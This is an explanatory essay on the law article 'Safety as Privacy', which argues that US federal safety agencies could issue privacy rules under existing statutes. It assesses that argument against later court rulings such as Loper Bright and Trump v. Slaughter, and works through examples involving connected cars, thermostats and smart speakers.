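# "Safety as Privacy" by Froomkin, Arencibia and Colangelo-Trenner: using US safety law to protect privacy in homes, vehicles and workplaces

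## Why the authors treat privacy as a part of safety

*Safety as Privacy* (2022) is an *Arizona Law Review* article about how US federal agencies could protect personal privacy under existing statutes. Its authors are A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phillip J. Arencibia and P. Zak Colangelo-Trenner, both practicing attorneys in Miami. The United States has no general statute on personal data and no federal agency in charge of privacy as such, but it has agencies responsible for protecting people from harm. The authors argue that these agencies can treat some losses of privacy as safety problems and write binding rules against them.

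"Safety as Privacy" examines six federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with dangerous household goods. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is included for its power over medical devices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers cars, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers aircraft, including drones, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers workplaces. All but the FTC have an explicit duty to protect the public from danger or injury. For the FTC, the authors rely on its general power over unfair practices. They say each agency has the discretion, "if not necessarily the duty", to demand better privacy practices from those it regulates, so an agency could choose not to act.

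In a January 2022 blog post, *New Paper*, Froomkin recalled that when he started the article about these agencies three or four years earlier, he looked for a source for a point he thought obvious, that privacy often makes people safer. He couldn't find a clear statement of it, though he found plenty of people explaining why anonymity makes everyone less safe. So he first wrote what he called the prequel, which became Froomkin and Colangelo's *Privacy as Safety* (2020).

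The gap in the literature was probably a little narrower than that account suggests. James Grimmelmann's essay *Privacy as Product Safety* (2010) had already likened the privacy problems of Facebook users to the product-safety problems of consumers. Ari Waldman's *Safe Social Spaces* (2019) starts from the premise that social technologies put both privacy and safety at risk, for example through harassment and surveillance by intimate partners. *Safety as Privacy* (2022) claims novelty on a more specific point. As far as its authors know, nobody had identified how much safety agencies could do for privacy with their existing powers.

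### Four kinds of safety

Froomkin and Colangelo argued in 2020 that privacy protects people in four overlapping ways: it makes them physically safer, gives them psychological security, makes them economically safer (including by shielding them from some forms of discrimination), and makes it safer to exercise political rights. They surveyed existing US law to show that lawmakers and courts already act on this connection between privacy and safety, even if they rarely state it.

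The link between privacy and safety is easiest to see when the danger is physical. Witness-protection programs hide where a person lives, and other laws conceal sensitive details about judges, police officers and jurors. New Jersey's current "Daniel's Law", for example, lets judges and police demand that nobody publish their home addresses online. In *Free Speech and Doxing*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss the state's highest court's recent decision to uphold the law, even as applied to news sites. The 2020 survey also covered rules that help people hide from stalkers, kidnappers, doxxers (who publish someone's personal details to expose them to harassment) and swatters (who use a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's door). Some rules even let lottery winners stay out of the news.

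The nearest legal protection for psychological safety is the right to keep intruders out of one's home and other intimate places, which the authors say also has physical and economic benefits. Their example for economic safety is whistleblower rules, because an employer who doesn't know who made a report can't fire that person for it. Froomkin and colleagues give no legal example for political safety when they restate the earlier paper in 2022, though the secret ballot seems an obvious candidate. They also mention in a footnote, but don't pursue, the idea that less surveillance might reduce stress and therefore illness.

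Froomkin and Colangelo sorted their examples by zones of life (personal, intimate, semi-private and public), a scheme they adapted from the privacy theorist Alan Westin. They found examples in every zone, but noted in their 2020 abstract that cases of physical safety "seem particularly frequent". This helps the agency argument, since preventing physical injury is the clearest purpose of a safety agency, but it leaves the other three kinds of safety with less support.

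The survey shows that American lawmakers accept that privacy can keep people safe. But in most of the examples, a legislature or a court created a specific protection against a specific danger. A skeptic could therefore argue that lawmakers say so when they want privacy for the sake of safety, and that an agency shouldn't assume it where they haven't.

### Break-ins and intended uses

The authors use the term "privacy gap" for an area where missing privacy protection puts people in danger. Their main examples are social media, drones and the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday devices that contain sensors or software and connect to the internet. IoT devices and drones expose their users and people nearby to surveillance and manipulation. Social media companies gather data about their users and their users' friends. Users also volunteer a lot of information about themselves, and the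 authors seem unsure what kind of rule, if any, would help with that.

These examples involve two dangers. Somebody may break into a device or take control of it, or the device may work exactly as its maker designed it and somebody may use the resulting data against the person it describes. For cars, the authors name both hackers who interfere with the controls and misuse of the data that a connected car produces, whether the carmaker intends the misuse or allows it through carelessness.

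Suppose a woman has left a violent partner, and her car reports its position to the manufacturer every few minutes. He could learn her new address by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the manufacturer's servers, then reading the car's location history. If he is unusually skilled, he might hack the car itself and disable the engine. But he might also find her without hacking anything. If his name is still on the account, the manufacturer's app will show him where the car is, as it would show any owner. Or if the manufacturer sells location records to a data broker, a firm that trades in personal information, he could buy them.

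These two routes have different remedies. Better passwords and encryption would stop the break-in but do nothing about the app or the broker, because everyone who handled the data there had permission to. Data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose, helps with both, since nobody can steal or sell a record that the manufacturer never kept. It does not help against the intruder who disables the engine, because he doesn't need her personal data.

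The example of a hijacked car can make the whole argument look stronger than it is. Hijacking is a safety problem by any definition, so NHTSA doesn't need a theory of privacy to be concerned about it. The theory is needed when a product works as intended and a third party later uses its data to injure someone. Examples of hacked brakes don't show whether a safety agency's authority extends to that kind of injury, which is the harder question.

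### How strong the link has to be

The authors' claim about how privacy relates to safety varies in strength. In the 2020 abstract, they write that in many cases "privacy is safety", and two sentences later they qualify this with "or at least that privacy enhances safety". In the 2022 abstract, they write that "privacy is or causes safety". In the 2022 article's conclusion, they claim that privacy often contributes to safety and is sometimes necessary for it.

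People can lose privacy without becoming less safe, so the two are not identical. A supermarket that records which coffee a customer buys learns something about him without putting him in danger. Privacy can also protect someone dangerous. Froomkin concedes in *New Paper* that anonymity sometimes lets bad actors act unseen, but insists that this is "far from the whole story". In the stalking example, a location log reveals the woman's new address, but a log from the stalker's car could prove that he had been parked outside her house.

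The legal steps that follow need only the weaker version. In rulemaking, an agency builds a factual record, publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments. It must settle a policy question, whether the problem is worth its time and money, and a legal question, whether a statute gives it power to act. Neither question requires a general theory of what privacy is. An agency that wanted carmakers to delete location records after a week would need evidence that stored records get people hurt, and an answer to commenters who say the police need them. The FTC has even less need for the strong version, because it can act against unfair practices under a test that does not mention safety. Such a practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

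The weaker version, though, supports rules only where somebody can point to a danger, so it doesn't justify regulating data collection that is merely distasteful. The authors accept this limit when they say that agencies should protect privacy "when the absence of privacy can create a danger".

A second difficulty is that the meaning of "safety" can change during the argument. The 2020 paper counts economic security as a kind of safety. The 2022 article then gives the CPSC the job of protecting consumers' "physical and financial privacy" and OSHA the job of protecting workers' financial safety at work. Whether a statute about injury covers an emptied bank account depends on how Congress worded it and how courts interpret it. Since Chevron deference ended in 2024, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

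### A second-best plan

Such rules would add to an already fragmented body of law. US privacy law is sectoral, meaning it covers particular industries or holders of data. Froomkin and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminsky, explain that much of it protects consumers only in their direct dealings with a company. The data broker in the stalking example has no dealings with the driver. The law also relies heavily on notice and consent, which in practice means long privacy policies that few people read.

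The alternative is an omnibus law, which covers personal data generally. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the standard example. It starts from a ban on processing personal data and then lifts the ban on six grounds:

- the person consents
- a contract requires the processing
- a legal obligation requires it
- it protects someone's vital interests
- it serves a task in the public interest
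- the data holder has a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override

These conditions apply no matter who holds the data. Their wording is broad, partly on purpose, because the regulation leaves companies to work out how to comply. In 1973 an advisory committee to a US government department drew up similar principles, the Fair Information Practices, which include data minimization, but the federal government never turned them into a general rule for private companies. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers only parts of the public sector.

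The authors say they are "inclined to agree" that an omnibus law would be better. They call their own plan "only second best" and defend it as easier to carry out, because it needs no new legislation.

In *Preemption and Privacy* (2009), the law professor Paul Schwartz argued against an omnibus federal privacy law that would preempt, or override, more tailored state laws. He said that states often notice a privacy problem first and try remedies that Congress hasn't thought of. For example, state law gave victims of identity theft a right to free copies of their credit reports before federal law did. Different states can also test different policies at the same time. Schwartz expected a preemptive federal statute to end much of this experimentation, and to discourage experiments in federal laws for particular sectors too. Froomkin and colleagues "tend to disagree", but they don't really argue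 the point. They note that others, including Bill Gates and Google, want an omnibus law, mention the hope of harmony with European rules, and leave a full comparison outside the scope of the article. They acknowledge the irony that the more agencies can achieve sector by sector, the stronger Schwartz's case becomes.

The authors also admit that fixing a problem piecemeal is politically risky, because it can make the whole problem seem less urgent and weaken the case for reform. They think the risk is worth taking because Congress is gridlocked.

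So far, events have supported the authors' view. The bill they had in mind in 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, never reached a vote on the House floor. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, passed a subcommittee in May 2024 but collapsed before the full committee could vote on it, according to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means its time for another round*. House Republicans introduced a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, on April 21, 2026, and it was still pending in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). In September, Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts saw little chance of Congress passing any such law this year, given the midterm elections and its other priorities.

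The SECURE Data Act is also close to what Schwartz feared. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, it would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, possibly including some sectoral ones. Twenty-two states now have data privacy laws. In exchange, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), people would get rights to correct and delete their data, to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, and an opt-in for sensitive data. They could not sue under the bill, which the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce. Its data minimization rule limits collection according to the purposes a company has disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the House subcommittee that companies could therefore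 keep collecting whatever they want as long as they disclose it in their privacy policies. If she is right, "second best" undersells the agency plan, at least compared with this bill. For example, a NHTSA rule requiring carmakers to delete old location records would protect the woman in the car more than a disclosure she never reads.

Congress is also considering narrower bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that key House members agreed in June on a children's online safety bill with privacy and data broker provisions. On December 3, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) announced the Federal Data Stewardship Act, which would let Americans hold the administration accountable for how it treats their personal data.

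## Whether existing statutes give the agencies this power

An agency that accepts the link between privacy and safety still needs a statute that lets it act. Congress described the six agencies' tasks in different words:

| Agency | What Congress told it to protect or police |
|---|---|
| FDA | the "safety and effectiveness" of medical devices |
| NHTSA | "motor vehicle safety", through minimum performance standards |
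| FAA | the "development and safety" of civil aeronautics |
| OSHA | "safe and healthful working conditions" |
| CPSC | the public, against "unreasonable risks of injury associated with consumer products" |
| FTC | consumers, against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" |

Froomkin and colleagues treat the first four as the easier cases, arguing that each agency need only adopt a broader understanding of safety. In a footnote they deny that the term is "even arguably vague". They say it is a common word, and that nobody should be surprised that new dangers arise or that a safety agency can respond to them.

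"Safety as Privacy" seems right that the word "safety" on its own covers new dangers, but Congress wrote about the safety of vehicles, devices, aviation and workplaces. The stalked woman's car was working perfectly when it reported her new address, so a carmaker could argue that her danger has nothing to do with *motor vehicle* safety. A judge could accept that argument and still agree that "safety" covers new dangers.

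The CPSC's statute leaves less room for interpretation than the FTC's, because Congress defined the key phrase, "risk of injury", as a "risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness".

### Chevron and its exception

When "Safety as Privacy" came out, a court reviewing one of these rules would have started with Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. The judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed the statute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court held that this applied even to ambiguities about how far an agency's own power extended, which "Safety as Privacy" proposed that agencies use.

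"Safety as Privacy" argued that a broader reading of "safety" should probably win under ordinary interpretation or at step one of Chevron, and that otherwise it "certainly should succeed" at step two. That fallback was strong because, according to ProMarket, agencies won almost 95 percent of the time when appellate courts found a statute ambiguous and deferred.

The exception was the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. "Safety as Privacy" traces the doctrine to *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The FDA had long denied that it could regulate tobacco, then claimed it could. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, saying that in "extraordinary cases" judges should hesitate before treating an ambiguity as a grant of power.

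In *NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022), the Court blocked an OSHA rule that would have required a vast number of employees to get vaccinated against COVID or take regular tests. The majority said that Congress must "speak clearly" when it grants powers on that scale, though it didn't use the words "major question". It also reasoned that Congress had let OSHA regulate workplace safety, not public health in general. This is much the same as the carmaker's objection.

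In *West Virginia v. EPA* (June 2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lacked clear authorization for a plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. Froomkin and colleagues read the case as reversing *Chevron* for very big issues, so that statutory ambiguity, which ordinarily helped the agency, counts against it on a major question.

"Safety as Privacy" argues that its proposals are too small to trigger the major questions doctrine. None of them would put an industry out of business, as the FDA's claim of authority over tobacco might have done. Some would help a very large number of people, but would help each person only a little. The paper adds that privacy harms are notoriously hard to express in money, which would help here because it makes a privacy rule look less economically significant. As a further precaution, it advises agencies to begin with rules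 that do consumers a lot of good without imposing large costs on many firms.

The advice about cheap rules is sensible. The point about money is less convincing, because an agency also has to justify its rule. The FTC's unfairness test, for example, requires weighing harm against benefits, which will be difficult for an agency that can't put a figure on the harm.

Two features of *West Virginia* worried the authors more. First, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that if an agency had never claimed a power before, that was a reason to doubt it had the power, and "Safety as Privacy" asks agencies to claim powers they haven't used. Second, the majority held it against the EPA that Congress had considered and rejected a similar program. "Safety as Privacy" objects that a failed bill has no legal force, since under the Constitution Congress makes law only by passing a bill through both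 houses and presenting it to the president. It adds that few reforms pass at the first attempt, and that if failed bills counted, new privacy rules "would be off the table". In a footnote, the authors wondered what a future Court might say if the American Data Privacy and Protection Act failed. That bill and its successor both failed, so an industry lawyer can now make the argument the authors feared.

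### What Loper Bright removed

In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", so judges must use their own judgment about what a statute means. *Stay Inside the Lines*, an article on the decision's effect on the FTC, says that the agency must now persuade courts that its reading of a statute is the best one, not merely a reasonable one.

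Froomkin and colleagues had anticipated this. They thought the Court might return to the practice before 1984, when judges decided what statutes meant but sometimes found an agency's view persuasive, or might approve only those rules that a statute "clearly and unambiguously" foresaw. If "that sweeping shift" occurred, they wrote, their arguments might end up in "the storage locker of history". The warning most naturally refers to the second, harsher possibility, and *Loper Bright* is closer to the first. Their argument can therefore still succeed, but they can no longer rely on courts deferring to an agency's reading of "safety" and must persuade them that their own reading is correct.

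An agency's own view of a statute can still carry some weight. The U.S. Supreme Court said that such views are especially useful when the agency adopted them around the time of the statute and has kept to them since. That doesn't help the proposal much, because "Safety as Privacy" calls for agencies to take a new view of statutes that are mostly at least 50 years old. The CPSC would also have to abandon its recent public position that privacy by itself is not a product hazard.

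The Court's discussion of delegation is more useful to them. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress may do this by telling the agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A reviewing court then enforces the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. One of the Court's examples is a safety law that requires operators of nuclear facilities to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard". Congress left it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.

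Congress similarly authorized the FTC to issue rules that "define with specificity" which acts or practices are unfair or deceptive. Froomkin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, who says Congress deliberately used vague language, including "unfair", in 1914 and again in 1938 so that the agency could deal with new problems as they arose. Thayer, in *If You're Worried About Lina Khan, Then Support Specific Authority Bills*, quotes Supreme Court precedents that recognize the FTC's "broad powers to declare trade practices unfair". As ProMarket points out, the FTC rarely relied on Chevron because it had this language, so the overruling of Chevron affects it less.

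The FTC's discretion has limits. In 1994 Congress wrote a test for unfairness into the statute, and judges now interpret that test independently. Before it proposes a rule, the FTC must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must give Congress advance notice.

The CPSC's position is weaker because Congress defined "risk of injury" itself instead of leaving the definition to the agency. The word "unreasonable" does give the CPSC some discretion, since it is the sort of flexible term the Court had in mind. The agency can therefore decide how much risk of injury is too much, but probably not what counts as an injury.

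### A thermostat under both regimes

Suppose a home thermostat uses a motion sensor to learn when people are home, and uploads a minute-by-minute record to its maker. The CPSC proposes a safety standard that would require thermostats to do this learning on the device and upload no such record. Three customers write in support. One woman's former husband used their shared account to find out when she would be alone, and attacked her. A man paid a blackmailer who had obtained his records, which showed that he had overnight visitors. Another man discovered that his employer had bought his records, and felt humiliated.

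Under Chevron, the CPSC could have interpreted "personal injury" to cover all three. Congress did not write "bodily injury", so a judge might well have found the phrase ambiguous and then asked only whether the broad reading was reasonable. The agency would have had a fair chance, and a major questions objection to a rule about one feature of thermostats would have been hard to sustain.

Judges now have to decide what "personal injury" means. "Safety as Privacy" asserts that the law recognizes it as a broad concept that includes nonphysical harm, but cites only an earlier paper by Froomkin and Colangelo for this. Some of that paper's examples involve nonphysical harm, but that doesn't show that Congress used "personal injury" in that sense when it created the CPSC in 1972.

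Tax law better supports the reading in "Safety as Privacy" that "injury" can include nonphysical harm. The tax code used to exempt damages for "personal injuries", and the Supreme Court accepted that these could include nonphysical injuries. In 1996 Congress changed the phrase to "personal physical injuries", which would have been unnecessary if the old wording had covered only bodily harm. The paper's reading is therefore possible as a matter of both English and law.

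This may not be the best reading of the statute. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, six justices interpreted the word "regulate" partly by looking at the words next to it. In the CPSC's definition, "personal injury" appears beside "death" and "serious or frequent illness", so it most naturally means harm to the body. That probably excludes the blackmailed man and the humiliated one, though the humiliated man might qualify under "serious illness" if the distress made him ill.

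The woman doesn't need the broad reading, because her injury is physical under any definition. The thermostat maker would argue that her former husband, not the product, created the risk, or that such attacks are too rare for the risk to be unreasonable. Their frequency is a question of fact, and courts still defer to agencies on facts. The CPSC would therefore do better to collect police reports of such attacks and leave the general theory of privacy out of its rule.

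The CPSC would also have to choose the right kind of rule, because its safety standards must consist of performance requirements for the product, or of warnings and instructions. A ban on uploading the record describes how the thermostat performs. But an order to delete old records from the maker's servers, or not to sell them, governs the company's behavior and is hard to see as a performance requirement for a thermostat. That kind of rule fits the FTC's statute better.

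### Major questions in 2025 and 2026

In the tariff case, President Trump had relied on a 1977 statute that lets presidents "regulate" importation in an emergency. The Court ruled against him six to three, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Ronald Levin adds that Barrett now regards the doctrine as nothing more than ordinary interpretation. Levin expects the doctrine to matter less than once seemed likely.

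This should slightly strengthen the case made in "Safety as Privacy", but Roberts still gave weight to novelty, finding it telling that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century. If judges can reject an agency's rule through ordinary statutory interpretation, as the thermostat example suggests they might with the CPSC, the rule will fail even under a weaker major questions doctrine.

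Lower courts have already applied these ideas to privacy rules, with mixed results. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule strengthening the privacy of reproductive health records under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy. A doctor named Purl sued, and Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk first blocked the rule only for her and her practice, as Georgetown's O'Neill Institute recounts. In June 2025 he struck down the reproductive health provisions nationwide. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, one of his reasons was that abortion and gender-affirming care are matters of great political significance. He accepted that HIPAA lets the department protect health information generally, but said the department needs clear words from Congress to create special protection for politically sensitive procedures.

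The advice to start with cheap rules is therefore incomplete, because a rule can cost very little and still raise a major question if it is politically controversial enough. An agency that limited location tracking near abortion clinics could face the same objection even if very few firms had to change anything.

The other case went better for privacy. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order requiring telephone companies to report breaches of customers' personal data, including accidental ones. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Upholds FCC Data Breach Notification Rules* (2025) notes that the rules explicitly cover Social Security numbers. The majority relied on a general provision about carriers' practices "in connection with" a communications service, which it read to include how a carrier handles notice of a breach (Davis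 Wright Tremaine, 2025). Froomkin and colleagues hope for this kind of reading, and the court adopted it after *Loper Bright*.

The court did this even though Congress had formally rejected earlier FCC privacy rules and the law forbids an agency to reissue a rule that is "substantially the same." Mayer Brown's *Sixth Circuit Allows Congressional Review Act Challenge* (2025) reports that the judges agreed to consider this objection but rejected it. A formal rejection is a much stronger signal from Congress than a bill that dies in committee, so the ruling somewhat eases the concern in "Safety as Privacy" about congressional inaction. The ruling may not last, because the full appeals court agreed on July 31, 2026, to rehear the case.

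### Critics of the FTC's power

The FTC has the best statutory wording of the six agencies but has also attracted the most opposition. In August 2022 it asked for public comment on a possible rule about "commercial surveillance", meaning the business of collecting and profiting from information about people. Before *Loper Bright*, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a policy group, warned that the end of *Chevron* could significantly affect that effort.

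*Return of the National Nanny*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, argues that such a rule would probably fail under the major questions doctrine. The title refers to a nickname the FTC earned in the 1970s, when it tried to ban television advertising aimed at children and Congress responded by cutting off its funds for several days. The FTC had justified its privacy project by saying that fraud and identity theft cost businesses and consumers billions of dollars, and the essay treats this as evidence of the project's vast economic significance. Froomkin and colleagues hoped that privacy harms would seem too hard to price to be major, but an agency that wants to show its rule is worthwhile has good reason to put a large price on them.

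The essay also argues that Congress has given the FTC privacy powers in particular sectors, which suggests that it didn't mean to grant a general one. But the essay concedes that the doctrine would be "far less of a threat" to a narrow rule. "Safety as Privacy" recommends starting with that kind of rule, so the two sides don't disagree much there.

Others object to the power itself. The Daily Economy's *Why FTC’s Data Privacy Rulemaking is Probably Unconstitutional* also relies on the major questions doctrine. *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate “Major Questions Doctrine”*, from NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argues that "unfair" and "deceptive" are too unclear to support privacy rules. That objection fits poorly with the statute, because Congress knew the words were broad, which is presumably why it told the FTC to define them with specificity. The objection is stronger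 as an argument that Congress shouldn't be allowed to delegate so much, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on that ground since 1935.

Rules that rest on a specific privacy statute are legally safer. Tech Policy Press notes that a privacy rule for children can rest on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, while one for teenagers would have to rely on the FTC's general power. Most of the proposals in "Safety as Privacy" would also have to rely on agencies' general powers.

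### Who decides whether to use the power

Froomkin and colleagues say only that agencies may act, so whether they do depends a lot on who runs them. In 2026, the president gained more control over who runs the FTC. Congress had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty, but President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming cause. On June 29, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that he could, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

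The decision leaves the FTC's power to make binding rules intact. The Court cited that power as proof that the agency exercises executive power, which the president must control. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but similar protections against removal at dozens of other bodies now look insecure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The CPSC had already lost its independence in practice, because earlier emergency rulings let the president dismiss its members (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The other four agencies are part of cabinet departments, which presidents already controlled.

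A president who wants or opposes privacy rules can therefore replace commissioners who disagree, so the rules may not survive a change of administration. Each reversal would also weaken the agency's position in court, because after *Loper Bright* judges give more weight to interpretations that an agency has held consistently.

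## What the article proposes for connected products, medical devices and cars

Most of the rules that Froomkin and colleagues want for household devices would come from the FTC, the closest thing the United States has to a privacy regulator. The FTC has brought hundreds of privacy and data security cases, including one that cost Facebook $5 billion. But it mostly pursues one company at a time, and cases usually end in a consent order, a negotiated settlement that binds only the company that signs it. In 2014 the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog counted about ten such actions a year, compared with an average of 170 privacy complaints.

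### The FTC and a speaker that records too much

Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something important to them. "Safety as Privacy" proposes that the agency make more use of the part about omissions. If a loss of privacy can be a hazard, a company that doesn't mention it has hidden a hazard from its customers. The article would have the FTC require companies to disclose all but trivial privacy risks.

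Froomkin and colleagues make their main precedent sound stronger than it is. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray out hot fuel, and did not properly warn farmers. In 1984 the FTC found this silence unfair but rejected the deception charge, because the commissioners did not think pure silence usually counts as deception. "Safety as Privacy" reports that the FTC held the silence to be deceptive, though it concedes elsewhere that the agency is reluctant to pursue "pure omissions". Unfairness therefore looks like the safer theory against a company that has said nothing.

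Suppose a voice-controlled speaker is meant to record when its owner says a command word, but often records without one and sends the clips to its maker. To call this unfair, the FTC would first have to show a substantial injury. Under its 1980 policy statement, that usually means lost money. Health and safety risks may also count, but emotional harm ordinarily doesn't. Embarrassment alone is therefore a poor basis for a case. A clip of a woman planning to leave a violent husband is a much better one because it could endanger her, and the FTC could act before he heard it, since a likely injury is enough. Small harms to many people can also add up to a substantial injury. The agency has sometimes gone further. In 2013 it settled with DesignerWare, whose software let rental stores secretly photograph people at home through the webcams of rented computers. The FTC didn't put a figure on anyone's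 loss, and because the case settled, no court tested its theory.

The injury must also be one that consumers can't reasonably avoid. The speaker's owner can't avoid a recording she doesn't know about. The maker might answer that its privacy policy mentions the recording, but the authors cite an estimate that reading every policy one agrees to would take 201 hours a year. Even people who read the policies might learn little from them. When FTC staff read the policies of 100 leading websites, only three explicitly mentioned letting other companies track visitors across devices.

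Finally, the FTC has to weigh the harm against the benefits, and the result depends a lot on how it describes the practice. If it describes the practice as recording, the maker can count every benefit of voice control in its favor. The FTC chose a narrower description in its case against Apple. After a parent typed a password to approve a child's purchase, Apple allowed further purchases for 15 minutes without asking again. The FTC objected to Apple's failure to tell parents about this window, not to the window itself, and a few words on an existing prompt would have solved the problem. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. By the same reasoning, the unfair practice here is recording people without letting them know, and a small light on the speaker would end it at little cost.

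That makes the case easier to win but narrows the remedy. The light lets people in the room know that the speaker is recording, but the maker still receives the clips and may keep them for years. To limit storage, the FTC would have to weigh the harms and benefits of storage itself, and the maker could then argue that old clips help it improve speech recognition.

Froomkin and colleagues propose that devices give off a light or a sound whenever they are sensing, and have an easily accessible switch that turns the sensors off. They would also require strong encryption, and at least two forms of identification to log in to the manufacturer's systems. Another rule would set standard meanings for common terms in privacy policies, such as "data sharing", so that a company using a term differently would automatically be deceiving people. They admit that a light costs more than a printed label,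 since it changes the design, and that the FTC might have to balance costs and benefits product by product.

"Safety as Privacy" favors general rules over individual cases partly because rules are easier to enforce. Once a rule exists, the FTC only has to prove that a company broke it, without showing again that the missing information mattered. A rule also applies to companies that the agency would never have had time to sue.

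The article's other reason is that a company that gets into trouble for an inaccurate privacy policy can write an accurate one and carry on as before. Froomkin has argued that even rational people accept such policies because of "privacy myopia". They consider only the small value of each piece of data on its own, although a data broker will combine it with thousands of others into a profile worth far more. This is a good argument, but it also counts against the article's proposals for standard terms and warning labels. Those are disclosure rules too, and a myopic buyer will ignore them or undervalue the information in them, whereas encryption doesn't depend on the buyer's judgment.

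The FTC took a first step toward what the article recommends in 2022, when it requested comments on commercial surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022), this could have led to comprehensive privacy rules. But the FTC had not proposed a rule when the administration changed in January 2025, and none appears to have followed. It did finish updating its children's privacy rule that month, under a statute written specifically to protect children's privacy. The article did not prompt the surveillance project, which the FTC had put on its agenda in December 2021, before the article came out.

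### Hazardization and the CPSC

The CPSC calls it "hazardization" when an otherwise safe product becomes dangerous because someone or something interferes with its data or code through its internet connection. In one of its examples, a badly designed app from another company causes a robotic vacuum to lose its way and fall down the stairs onto a small child. In another, hackers shut down the heating in an elderly person's home on a bitterly cold day.

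Privacy plays no part in either accident. The vacuum could fall on the child even if its map of the house stayed secret. The CPSC made the same distinction in 2018 and 2019, when it declined to treat privacy and data protection as product hazards "absent an associated unreasonable risk of injury". "Safety as Privacy" argues that this is too narrow, relying on a broad reading of "personal injury" that courts may well reject.

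But the CPSC's sentence could already cover privacy problems that get people physically hurt, like the thermostat record that led a man to his former wife. The definition of hazardization fits such cases less well because it depends on interference with data or code. A former husband who logs in to a shared account with a valid password hasn't obviously interfered with either.

"Safety as Privacy" proposes that the CPSC set minimum security standards for connected products and protect consumers' information from unauthorized access, whether the weakness is a flaw or part of the design. The agency could then require manufacturers to have their devices certified by independent testers, who would try to break in as a criminal would. Federal law already provides a model by requiring approved laboratories to test children's products. Manufacturers would also publish the standards they follow,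 so that the FTC could sue any that lied about them. The tests would catch weak passwords and unencrypted traffic, but they would not stop a manufacturer from selling the data.

The CPSC is now too weak to attempt something this ambitious. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in May 2025, and another departure that August left Peter Feldman as the only commissioner. The administration has also proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services. The CPSC does not appear to have issued any privacy or security standard for connected products.

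The closest thing to the article's testing proposal is the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a label the FCC created in March 2024 for connected consumer products that pass a laboratory's security tests. The FCC used its existing powers over radio devices, which is the approach the article takes. Because the label is voluntary, a manufacturer that knows its product is insecure can leave it off.

### Medical devices

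Some medical devices can kill their users if the wrong person controls them. As with a hijacked car, this danger is clear without a theory of privacy. In 2011 an experimenter found it wasn't hard to take over an insulin pump and deliver a lethal dose. Medtronic later recalled remote controllers for some of its MiniMed pumps, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Someone with specialized equipment could have made a pump deliver too much insulin, causing dangerously low blood sugar, or stop delivering it.

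The theory matters more for the data these devices collect because nobody can replace a medical history the way a bank can replace a stolen card number. A thief can also use a patient's name and insurance number to get treatment, leaving the patient with the bills, or threaten to reveal a diagnosis.

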